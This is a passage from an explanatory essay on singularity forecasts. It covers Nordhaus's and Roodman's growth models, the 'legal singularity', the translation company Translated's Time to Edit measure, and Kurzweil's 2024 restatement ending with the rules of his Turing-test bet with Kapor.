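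Production can do more, because computers also help to make computers. What matters here is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper. At 1, a 1% change in relative prices shifts the ratio of machines to workers by 1%. The standard formula that economists use for this gives very different results on either side of that value. The following figures assume a fixed workforce, machines and workers that begin with equal shares of income, and a millionfold increase in the effective amount of information capital:

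| Elasticity of substitution | Output grows by a factor of | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 42,000 | 94% |

In the first row, output can never grow more than 16-fold, however many computers people build, because some jobs always need a person. In the last row, machines can replace people well enough that human labour no longer limits output.

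If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, output eventually becomes proportional to AK, where K is the quantity of information capital and A its productivity. If people save and invest a constant share of output, K's growth rate is proportional to output divided by K, and therefore to A. So if A improves by 10% a year, the growth rate of capital also rises by about 10% a year, for example from 20% to 22%, then to just over 24%. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. The result is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve of 2001. Such a curve doesn't reach infinity in finite time, so Nordhaus had to choose a threshold for the singularity. He chose growth of more than 20% a year, at which the economy doubles in under four years.

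Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and a 10% yearly improvement in capital. Growth stayed unremarkable for decades, then exceeded the range of the chart after about seventy years. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, even as workers' share of total income fell towards zero. Contrary to a common assumption, a workforce that machines have made dispensable need not become poor, but this holds only while machines are imperfect substitutes. He notes that workers for whom machines were perfect substitutes would see their wages fall with the price of machines.

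The draft sets out six tests on American data, most of which run to about 2014:

| If a singularity is coming | What the data showed | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Ambiguous: the estimates are too close to 1 to tell | None |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed: up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100 |
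| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 | None |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, although the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | More than a century away |
| Productivity is speeding up outside information technology, a sign of gains that statisticians miss | Failed | None |

Only two of the six tests passed. The date of 2100 comes from the simulation, in which growth exceeds 20% a year once capital's share of income reaches 80%. That share was about 40% in American business and, rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, would reach 80% in 85 years. Nordhaus gave a margin of twenty years either way and called such projections primitive.

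The tests may be worse than primitive if the elasticity changes. Nordhaus found no reason why it should stay constant, and it could jump. For example, going from two pilots in an aircraft to one doubles the productivity of pilots, but going from one to none makes it infinite. The data up to 2014 describe machines that nearly always needed an operator, so they are rather weak evidence about machines that don't. An economy could fail all six tests until shortly before such machines arrived. Readers discussing the paper in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* raised a related objection, that Nordhaus relied on fairly few, short-term data. One of them still counted slowing productivity as evidence against an early singularity, and put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50%. That seems a fair reading, since the tests show that no singularity had begun by 2014 but give weaker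 evidence about the decades after that.

Nordhaus kept the idea of acceleration and discussed superintelligence as its possible cause, but his threshold does not require a superhuman mind, a merger of humans and machines, or an unforeseeable future. Robots of ordinary intelligence could meet it if they could do nearly every job, including building more robots. Conversely, if the elasticity is below 1, factories could produce Kurzweil's billionfold quantity of computing in 2045 while the economy grew at 2%, held back by tasks that still needed people.

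A merger would also make the third test harder to apply. If a worker's brain implant did most of her thinking, statisticians would have to decide whether her salary was income from labour or from capital. If they called it labour, capital's share might never reach 80%, even in a world that closely matched Kurzweil's description.

### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Where Nordhaus looked for changes in a few decades of American data, David Roodman fitted a curve to twelve thousand years of world output. Roodman worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economic history made a drastic change this century plausible. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, took von Foerster's population equation, applied it to gross world product and added chance. Leaving out the exact form of the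 random term,

dy/dt = sy^(1+B) + δy + random shocks

where y is world output, s sets the speed, δ allows for depreciation and other steady influences, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large tends to grow about 3.5 times as fast. That is enough for a finite-time singularity.

The random shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman used them to simulate history many times. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the model puts the probability that the explosion never comes at about one in 10⁶⁹, though Roodman had hoped that chance would make infinite output merely possible. The median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way.

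The date's closeness to 2045 looks like a coincidence, because Roodman used no data on computing and Kurzweil's calculation used none on world output. The date also depends heavily on the choice of data. When Roodman fitted the same model to population alone, the median date moved to 2175. When he used output per person, the median simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE, so the model doesn't suit that series. The tiny odds against an explosion are valid only if the equation is the right one, which is the main thing in doubt.

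Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tests the model by predicting each period from earlier ones. Output grew much faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and more slowly than predicted after 1990. The errors come in long runs, which suggests that the model is missing something. The gap between predicted and actual output has widened since the paper was written. The simple curve Roodman drew towards 2047 has world output rising by about two thirds between 2019 and 2026, but it actually rose by about a fifth.

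Roodman's model has a basis in theory as well as in historical data. Roodman shows that conventional growth theory gives the same result if every input can grow out of output. His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Investing that output raises each input to 2. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. Investing that raises each input to 6 and output to 36, and another round brings output to 1,764. Each input grows by its own square, as in von Foerster's law. Economists usually get steady growth because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes.

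After the nineteenth century, more output probably stopped leading to more people. For most of history, more food had meant more children, and more people had meant more ideas. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, explains that if ideas get harder to find, the population must grow just to keep economic growth constant. Such models are consistent with the fact that growth hasn't risen since 1880. They also predict that growth would accelerate again if more output again led to more researchers. Machines able to do research could restore the link between output and ideas, since a richer economy can build more of them. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* therefore finds no good reason in economics to dismiss explosive growth this century.

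The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the same history as a series of separate exponential phases, each much faster than the last. According to Kling, Hanson suggested that a new phase might begin within roughly a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less. That growth would be as dramatic as Roodman's explosion, but the equations would not produce an infinity.

Roodman did not believe in infinite output either. He took the infinity to mean that the economy would reach conditions where his equation fails because something it omits starts to matter. For example, new technology takes time to spread, and that delay alone keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. People also change what they consume and invest when circumstances change. The most serious omission is natural resources. When he added a stock of them that economic activity uses up, output took off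 as before, then collapsed once the stock was exhausted. He concluded that the human economy is unstable and might "spike or plunge", with AI as the most plausible cause of a spike.

Roodman's use of "singularity" is closer to the word's original mathematical sense than anything in Kurzweil's book. He dropped the claim that the event must be a triumph of technology. An economic collapse in 2045 would fit his reading, as would a boom without brain implants.

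### Growth models in 2025 and 2026

The spread of AI has revived both the question of whether demand keeps up with falling prices and the question of whether AI research can reinforce itself. Quiggin found that his old review still covered the first, and republished it in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle that compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He posted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with a new introduction in which he asks whether demand for AI's output will grow fast enough, as its price collapses, to pay for the data centres. He expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents appear. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, he expects society to benefit a good deal but investors to lose most of their money. He finds the second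 outcome a bit more plausible, though he says nobody can be sure.

Chip sales so far suggest the opposite. If only the price had changed, Epoch AI's growth rates for computing per dollar and for total computing sold would imply an elasticity of about 2.3, far above the knife-edge. But AI also improved greatly, which would have raised demand at any price. Chip buyers are also mostly companies that hope to sell computing later, so their spending reflects the demand they expect, and Quiggin doubts that actual demand will meet those expectations.

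For the second question, economists usually work with some version of this equation:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology and R the amount of research. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. With a fixed human workforce and β above zero, the growth rate of A falls steadily. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that R rises in proportion to A. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

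- If λ is greater than β, progress runs to infinity at a definite date.
- If they are equal, progress is exponential.
- If β is greater, the growth rate falls, even though machines do all the work.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this feedback and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it costs more. Ideas getting harder to find makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because β can be above zero and still smaller than λ. Roodman had likewise argued that growth in the economy as a whole can accelerate even as ideas become more expensive.

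The article contrasts this with a report by the evaluation group METR, which had access to unpublished data from the AI company Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The two findings are compatible because progress speeds up when AI takes over part of the research, whether or not the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. It is therefore impossible to tell from the acceleration alone which exponent is larger.

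### The legal singularity

In 2016 Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, proposed a "legal singularity" in his article *The Path of the Law*. He meant a future state in which law is almost completely specified and legal uncertainty has nearly disappeared, because AI can analyse far more legal material than any lawyer, and much faster. This use of the word does not involve an intelligence explosion. Alarie later expanded the idea into a book with Abdi Aidid.

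A delivery firm may want to know whether the law treats its drivers as employees or independent contractors. The rules typically list several factors, such as who sets the hours and who owns the van, but not how much each one counts. A lawyer can compare the firm with earlier cases and give an opinion, but the firm finds out for certain only if someone sues. A program trained on all the earlier rulings might predict the result in seconds. If such predictions became reliable in every field, and lawmakers used them to find and close gaps in the rules, people who agreed on the facts would rarely have reason to argue about the law, though courts would still have to settle disputes about the facts.

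The main objection is that much of law is contested as well as unclear. The firm and its drivers may both know exactly how a court would rule today, and the drivers may still think the ruling would be wrong and try to change it. Better prediction helps them estimate their chances, but it doesn't settle what an employer owes its workers. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that the rule of law depends on people being able to contest how others interpret it. Frank Pasquale defended "a rule of persons, not machines" in the title of a 2019 article, and Robert Weber asked in 2021 whether the legal singularity would "hollow out law's normative core".

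Predicting rulings from past cases also favours existing law. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A program trained on the rulings of the previous half-century might well have predicted the opposite. If judges had deferred to it, their ruling would have become data for later predictions, and the law would have become more certain partly because it had stopped changing.

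A defender of Alarie could reply that much legal uncertainty benefits nobody. Most firms that ask how to classify a worker or deduct an expense want an answer more than a debate about justice. This argument is persuasive for much of tax law but far less so for constitutional rights. Near-complete certainty may therefore be achievable in some fields, but a legal system could have it everywhere only by stopping people from reopening old questions.

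Alarie kept the idea that growing computing power leads to a transformed state of affairs, but dropped the runaway process and the superhuman mind. He also reversed Vinge's meaning, using "singularity" for the point where prediction succeeds almost completely rather than the point where it fails. Alarie's singularity and Kurzweil's could each happen without the other. Good prediction software could make tax law nearly certain decades before 2045, with no merger of people and machines. Kurzweil's singularity would probably make law less certain for a time, because courts would have no precedent for deciding who is liable for a decision that a person and her implant made together.

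## A translation company measures its "speed to singularity", 2022 to 2026

Translated is a company in Rome that sells the work of professional translators together with its own machine translation software. The linguist Isabelle Andrieu and the computer scientist Marco Trombetti founded it in 1999. In September 2022 Trombetti, its chief executive, gave the opening talk at a machine translation conference in Orlando and showed a chart of how long professionals took to correct machine translations. That time had been falling in a nearly straight line for years. About three months later the company published the chart and presented it as the first measurement of how fast AI was approaching the singularity.

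Translated used "singularity" in a parity sense, to mean the moment when a machine equals skilled people at one measured task. Like Alarie's legal singularity, this involves no runaway process or superhuman mind, though Translated gave a number and Alarie did not.

### One second per word

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines the singularity as the point at which top professionals check a machine's translation as quickly as a colleague's translation that needs no edits. Checking a translation that needs no edits takes them about one second per word. Trombetti told the language-industry news site Slator (2022) that a translator needs about ten seconds to read and approve a perfect ten-word sentence.

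The company has also worded the definition in ways that make it easier to meet. In the same interview, Trombetti compared the machine's translation with another professional's, without requiring the professional's to be perfect. Imminent's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters*, an article from the company's research centre, describes the colleague's translation as one that "may or may not require editing". By Translated's figures, a machine translation that a top translator has corrected still contains about ten errors per thousand words, and a second reviewer removes only half of them. Checking and correcting an ordinary colleague's work must therefore take more than one second per word, so a machine could match colleagues well before its own translations could be edited that quickly.

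Trombetti told Slator that the company also used a stricter test internally, to avoid fooling itself. The machine had to make fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, deliver within half a second, and cost a thousandth as much as a human translator. He included the price because the company could already have built a much larger model that beat people at some jobs, but it would have cost ten times as much as a person and nobody would have bought it.

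### Timing the translators

Translated's measure, Time to Edit (TTE), is the number of seconds a professional spends checking and correcting a segment of text, usually a sentence, divided by the number of words in it. A twelve-word sentence that takes 24 seconds has a TTE of two seconds. Translated collects the times through Matecat, a program that shows translators a machine's suggestion and records what they do with it.

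Researchers have more often used automatic scores, the best known of which is BLEU. It counts how many words and phrases a machine's translation shares with a human one. Trombetti argued that such scores had stopped working as machines improved. A sentence with a single wrong character can get an almost perfect score, even though a translator may need a long time to work out what it should say.

Later results support him. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's main annual competition. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair, including English to Egyptian Arabic, where human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested automatic scores by planting errors in the human translations that serve as the standard. When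 they swapped one name for another, such as Pablo Picasso for a lesser-known painter, none of the scores they tested caught it reliably.

The published trend uses more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. Trombetti told Slator that some 10,000 people had produced 90% of the data. They worked first with Google's systems and later mostly with the company's own ModernMT, which learns from a translator's corrections while she works. To compare different years, Translated kept only completed jobs of high quality, and only sentences for which translators had no earlier translation on file. It also limited the data in these ways:

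- The target language had to be English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, for which machines have plenty of training text.
- Large customers' jobs were out, because those customers had specially adapted systems that did far better than average.
- So were conversions within one language, such as British to American English.
- The company dropped segments that took more than ten seconds per word, which suggested an interruption or an unusually hard passage.
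- It also dropped segments that translators had left unedited.

The trend describes the easiest cases for a machine because of the languages chosen. Leaving out the large customers, however, made the results look worse. The ten-second limit probably also makes progress look slower, because the machines of 2015 must have produced more sentences that took very long to repair, and removing those lowers the early average most.

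TTE could also fall because translators checked less carefully as they came to trust the machine, or because their software became easier to use. Translated responds that the quality of the finished translations stayed about the same, as did the time people took to approve a perfect sentence. This is reasonable evidence against careless checking and faster reading, but translators may still have become quicker at repairing a machine's typical mistakes after seeing them for seven years.

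### The sentences nobody edited

Translated says it removed unedited sentences because they "don't provide information about TTE". But its one-second threshold is the time people take to approve a translation without editing it. The filter also removes the kind of sentence Trombetti used in his best argument for measuring time. He described two acceptable translations, one fluent and one awkward, and pointed out that only the time a translator takes to approve them shows the difference.

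Vadehra et al. (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, studied how long people take to correct text that a grammar tool has already edited. Deciding whether a sentence needed correction was among the factors that most affected the time. So even the sentences people leave unchanged take work, and the number of these sentences grows as machines improve.

Suppose that a good sentence takes one second per word to approve, a faulty one takes three seconds per word to fix, and the machine improves only by producing more good sentences:

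| Sentences that need no edits | Average over all sentences | Average over edited sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 50% | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 1.2 seconds | 3 seconds |

The machine in the last row is nearly at the singularity by Translated's definition, but the company's method would show no progress. The average could even rise, because simple mistakes probably disappear first, leaving translators with the hard ones. *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed*, by Phrase, another translation software maker, keeps untouched segments in its averages for this reason. With them included, the average in its example falls from 4.8 to 3.6 seconds, reflecting the improvement.

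The filter also makes the threshold nearly impossible to reach, because translators have to read a sentence before they can edit it. If a ten-word sentence takes ten seconds to read and five to fix, its TTE is 1.5 seconds, and any edit at all keeps it above one second unless the translator reads faster than usual. The published line should therefore flatten out before it gets to one second, however good the machines become. Progress up to 2022 was probably faster than the chart shows, but the chart is a poor guide to when translators will have nothing left to correct.

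### Extending the line

*AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023), from the technology news site The Next Web, reports that TTE fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022. If it kept falling at that average rate of 0.21 seconds a year, it would drop the last second in a little under five years, around 2027. Warner's *The Great Gap* gives the company's date as 2028, and the company's head of content told him it could be a year earlier or later.

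The same two figures are compatible with other curves. TTE might fall by a constant percentage, which works out at 7.7% a year, or the gap between TTE and one second might shrink by a constant percentage, in this case 12% a year:

| Year | Straight line | TTE falls by a constant percentage | Gap above one second shrinks by a constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
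| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2027 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2031 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The second curve reaches one second around 2031. The third never reaches it, and would still be at 1.05 seconds in 2045.

Translated preferred the straight line because its data from 2015 to 2022 look straight, a pattern that surprised the company. It explains the pattern by arguing that each equal gain in quality takes many times more resources than the last, and that resources have grown exponentially. It cites a doubling of computing power every two years and a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms between 2012 and 2019. Over seven years, together these would multiply effective computing by about 500, which produced a reduction of 1.5 seconds. Quiggin described the same relation for weather forecasts.

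That could explain a straight line while machines still have plenty of errors to get rid of, but not one that continues indefinitely, because the time per word would reach zero in 2031 and then become negative. A translator who takes 3.5 seconds per word gets through about 1,000 words an hour. At 2 seconds the figure is 1,800, and at 1 second it is 3,600. If the time per word falls in a straight line, the number of words per hour follows von Foerster's doomsday curve and becomes infinite in 2031. Translated's trend therefore does contain a mathematical singularity, but it comes nearly five years after the one the company was forecasting. Like the population curve, the trend has to break before that date, and the data up to 2022 don't show whether it breaks above or below one second.

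Even so, this is one of the better singularity forecasts. Translated said publicly what it would measure, what value would count and roughly when to expect it, so the forecast can be proved wrong. Nobody could check Kurzweil's billionfold claim for 2045 by timing a task. Other translation companies could also repeat the measurement on their own records, and Matecat is open source.

### From seconds to errors

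If TTE had kept falling in a straight line, it would be about 1.1 seconds in 2026. Only Translated knows whether it is. The latest published figure still seems to be the two seconds from 2022, which OKDIARIO, a Spanish news site, gave as the current value in an article written after late 2025. Translated's undated *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* repeats that TTE has fallen in a straight line for over a decade and that the company is moving toward a "singularity".

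Translated has meanwhile begun to track its progress by another measure, errors per thousand words. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts this under the heading "Our Progress Toward Language Singularity". Lara, the company's newer translation model, makes 2.4 errors per thousand words, according to Translated's *The Power of Languages*. In 2022 the company had estimated that machine translation made around 50, and its internal test required fewer than five. Lara had therefore passed that test, unless it was too slow or too expensive. The company nevertheless planned to use 2025 to "approach language singularity further", so the goal had apparently moved.

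A second experiment in the same assessment had less flattering results. Translated took 300 English sentences from real jobs in tourism, finance and technology and had Lara and three competing systems translate them into nine languages. Three professionals judged each translation without knowing which system had produced it. At least two of the three found Lara's version fit for professional use in 65% of cases, compared with 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

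A 35% rejection rate is hard to reconcile with 2.4 errors per thousand words. If sentences average twenty words, a thousand words make fifty sentences, so 2.4 errors can affect at most about one sentence in twenty. The rates differ partly because Translated counted errors in chats, reviews and product descriptions, which are less demanding than a bank's documents. The judges may also have rejected sentences that were correct but clumsy. In 2025 one could reasonably say that Lara was as good as a professional or that it failed a third of the time, depending on the texts and what the judges were asked.

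Translated released Lara's third version in July 2026. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) gives no TTE and no date for a singularity. It says that a slower "reasoning" mode cuts errors nearly in half, so the ordinary mode's output still contains errors for translators to correct.

### Human parity, claimed and reached

Claims that machines translate as well as people are much older than Translated's chart. In 1954, after the first public demonstration of machine translation, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM said they needed at most five years to perfect it for Russian. According to Imminent's article, Google claimed near-human quality in 2016 based on amateurs' judgments of a few hundred news sentences.

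Microsoft made the most careful of the early claims in 2018. As Warner explains, its researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations, and announced that they had reached it for Chinese and English. A group at the University of Zurich repeated the comparison with whole documents. Judges preferred the machine 50% of the time when they saw isolated sentences, but only 37% of the time when they saw the full text. Microsoft's result was true of sentences, but people mostly need translations of documents. In a document, a sentence that looks fine alone may call a woman "he", or use a different word from the previous sentence for the same thing.

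Since then, machine translation has caught up on documents too, at least in some languages. The organisers of the annual competition, known as WMT, enter professional human translations alongside the machine ones and have experts mark the errors in all of them. Kim and colleagues found that the human translations ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. For English to German, the human translation ranked first of 13 entries in 2023, and a year later the two human entries ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

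The 2025 round used harder texts and whole documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 16 language pairs. Human translations made the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had one. Kocmi and colleagues give scores out of 100 for most pairs, including these:

| Language pair | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
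| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The machine did best in languages with a lot of training text, though Japanese was an exception. A tie with human translation can mean little. In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the machine translations were largely unusable, but the human translation scored no better, so the human translation or the judging was probably flawed too. Judges often disagreed, and the correlation between their scores for the same texts ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic.

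The human translators in these contests were professionals, but nobody had reviewed their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require. Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of the human segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. So by Translated's looser definition, which only requires the machine to match a colleague, the singularity in translation had arrived for several major languages by 2024 or 2025, ahead of the straight line. It had not arrived by the strict definition, since the best system for English to Italian, a pair that Translated tracks, scored 79.4, and translators still have to correct work of that quality.

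The contest's organisers also timed the judges as they read each text, marked its errors and scored it, which provides an outside check on the one-second threshold. The judges for Italian took 1.0 second per word, the same as Translated's figure, but the averages ranged from 0.3 seconds for Ukrainian to 1.5 for Russian and Chinese. If checking speed varies this much between teams, a threshold in seconds means little unless the same kind of people do the checking every year. Translated's large and fairly stable pool of freelancers is an advantage here.

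Some professional requirements are still difficult for machines. Christopher Kurz, who manages translation at the German wind turbine maker ENERCON, told Warner that machines couldn't yet follow a client's style guide, and that people mistake readable text for correct text. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that in a contest to translate scientific texts between English and Turkish, models still fell well behind human experts at using the terms the experts had prescribed. According to OSnews' *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, which cites the news site 404 Media, Wikipedia's editors restricted a group of paid contributors after their AI translations added false statements to articles. Kim and colleagues also found unsupported additions in every set of human translations they examined.

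### Is translation nearly general intelligence?

Translated's claim about AI as a whole depends on one sentence in its report, which says, without naming any, that many AI researchers consider solving translation "the closest thing to producing Artificial General Intelligence". Kirti Vashee, who wrote Imminent's article, calls translation "AI-complete", meaning that a machine can do it fully only if it can do everything else human intelligence does.

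There is a good argument behind this. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who finds his toy box. To translate "pen," one has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and texts depend on countless others like it. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, while others concluded that a machine able to do it would have to understand the world. Good had already linked such translation to programming computers in ordinary language, and the two did arrive at about the same time.

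The recent history of AI also supports some link. Researchers used the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, for translation before OpenAI built its GPT models on it. General-purpose models then became some of the best translators, although nobody had built them mainly for that. Lara 3, which Translated trained specifically for translation, only narrowly beat the best general models when people compared them blind on WMT's 2025 texts. If translation were a separate skill, a company with 27 years of experience in it should have won easily.

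But a translator works from a text that somebody else has written, so she doesn't have to decide what to say, find out whether it is true, plan a project or notice that the wrong problem is being solved. A machine can therefore be excellent at translation and poor at work that requires those things. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro outdid professional translators in many languages but couldn't reliably carry out a long piece of work by itself. A system can also gain skill in translation without gaining general ability. In the Turkish contest, a small model trained for the task beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.2 at correcting translations.

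Even if translation is AI-complete, meaning that perfect translation requires general intelligence, a machine that has removed half of its translation errors isn't necessarily halfway to general intelligence, because the errors that need the deepest understanding may well be the last to go. A line that falls steadily from 3.5 seconds to 2 measures how much editing is left, not how far away AGI is. AGI would also not be the singularity in Good's or Kurzweil's sense.

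### How a forecast about editing became one about humanity

The confusion began with the company's own press release of 20 December 2022. In it, Translated (2022) announced that it had measured the speed toward singularity in artificial intelligence, which it defined as "the point in time at which AI will equal human intelligence". Two sentences later, it wrote about "the singularity in translation". The version Translated (2022) posted on its website a day later leaves out the definition but uses both phrases. Trombetti told Slator that the study was about the singularity "in general, not just in the language", and then defined it by the time translators take to edit.

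He was more careful elsewhere. In *The approaching singularity*, an interview with the trade magazine MultiLingual, he distinguished a "language singularity" from machines becoming more intelligent than people, and said the date was hard to predict. He told TNW that he expected the language singularity within the decade for the ten biggest languages and texts of average difficulty, that it had already happened in a few fields, and that it might never come for some rare languages. TNW reported these caveats and called his definition questionable, but still used the phrase "timeline to singularity" in its headline.

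Most of the qualifications disappeared as the story spread. PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* defined the singularity as the moment when technology begins to replicate itself uncontrollably, and described this as likely to follow once the company's software matched human translators, though the writer doubted whether progress in language could predict it. Translated had not predicted this. It expected ten times as many requests for professional translation and a hundredfold rise in demand for machine translation, and its report states that "machines won't ever replace humans".

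PC Gamer had taken the story from Popular Mechanics, which reported in January 2023 that humanity might reach the singularity within seven years. That matched the latest date Trombetti had given TNW for the biggest languages, the end of the decade. Popular Mechanics reran the story in later years with a smaller number in the headline. In August 2025, the blog survival8 (2025) retold it as five years away and still gave two seconds per word as the current figure. Nobody had added a new measurement, so the countdown had shortened only because time had passed.

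In July 2025 Popular Mechanics also published *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (Orf, 2025). This headline refers to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, whereas the five-year countdown was about how long translators in six languages take to correct a sentence, so the fifteen-year difference is not a delay.

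## Kurzweil's restatement of 2024 and how his forecasts stand

Most of the countdown stories about Kurzweil draw on *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which he published in June 2024 at age 76. He kept both his earlier dates, 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. "I'm sticking with that prediction," he said of 2045 in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). But he revised what he expects to happen in 2045 and how large the change will be.

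### The precursor becomes the event

In his new introduction, Kurzweil writes that nanotechnology will let people expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". He wants programs in data centres to link to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our abstract thinking, and act as extra layers of it. People would then have "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". He now calls this event the singularity.

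In 2005, Kurzweil described the merger of humans and machines as a precursor to runaway self-improvement by machines. In his 2024 book, self-improving AI comes first, in the 2030s, and the merger is the main event.

Under Kurzweil's 2005 calculation, chip production alone could have brought about the singularity on time, even if nobody had an implant. The new definition requires devices in people's heads, however much computing the world builds, but Kurzweil still takes the year from the price of computing.

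The book is also unclear about when the merging takes place. According to its jacket, people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by 2045. In the first chapter, Kurzweil places that connection in the 2030s, when the machine part of a mind would already have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, rising to millions of times by 2045. On the chapter's timeline, people would have merged with AI years before the singularity, and 2045 would mark a level on a smooth curve, as it did in his 2005 book.

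Kurzweil is more explicit than before that "singularity" is a metaphor. He writes that rates of change will not become infinite, and that he chose the word because people can't comprehend such a shift with their present intelligence. He expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. He described the change more mildly on the radio show Science Friday, saying that thinking with the cloud would "feel the same", much like using a phone without having to type.

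### From a billion to a million

The billionfold figure in Kurzweil's 2005 book is for a year's new computers relative to all human brains, while the millionfold figure in his 2024 book is for a person's enlarged mind relative to their own biological brain.

Kurzweil's wording changed before his number did. In a 2009 interview, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he predicted a billionfold expansion of "the intelligence of our human machine civilization", which still counts humans and machines together. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, written after a conference in 2011, instead compares the two, with computers exceeding the intelligence of all humanity a billion times. In 2017 he told Futurism's *Kurzweil's Predictions* that people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created. "Our" could refer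 to civilisation or to each of us. By 2022, before the book came out, he was giving the figure as "many millions fold" on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*.

The two figures can both be true, but only in a rather odd world where almost none of the computing in 2045 extends people's minds. Suppose each of ten billion people has a brain worth 10¹⁶ cps and enlarges it a millionfold, to 10²² cps. Together they have 10³² cps. In the 2005 calculation, the computers added in 2045 alone provide 10³⁵ cps, so at least 99.9% of that year's computing would be doing something else. It would be a stretch to call all of it an expansion of human intelligence. The introduction to the new book doesn't explain the change.

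The million is much easier to reach. If the price trend in the 2024 book continues, $1,000 will buy about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ cps in 2045, so one person could buy the computing capacity of a million brains for about $1.8 million. Using the lowest estimates of the brain's capacity that Kurzweil has mentioned, it would cost about $18,000. People could also share machines, since few would need their full capacity all day. The same trend falls short of what the 2005 calculation requires by a factor of millions.

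The benefit of the extra computing is less clear. If each equal gain in ability requires doubling the computing, a millionfold increase gives only about twenty such gains. That might still be an enormous change, but calling it "a million times as intelligent" would be misleading.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's 2029 date comes with a formal test. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules for his bet with Mitchell Kapor. A committee of three runs the test: each of the two men or a stand-in, and a third member whom the other two choose. It appoints three judges and three "foils", who are people unknown to the judges. A trial goes like this:

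1. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
2. The computer and the foils all try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge declares every candidate human or machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
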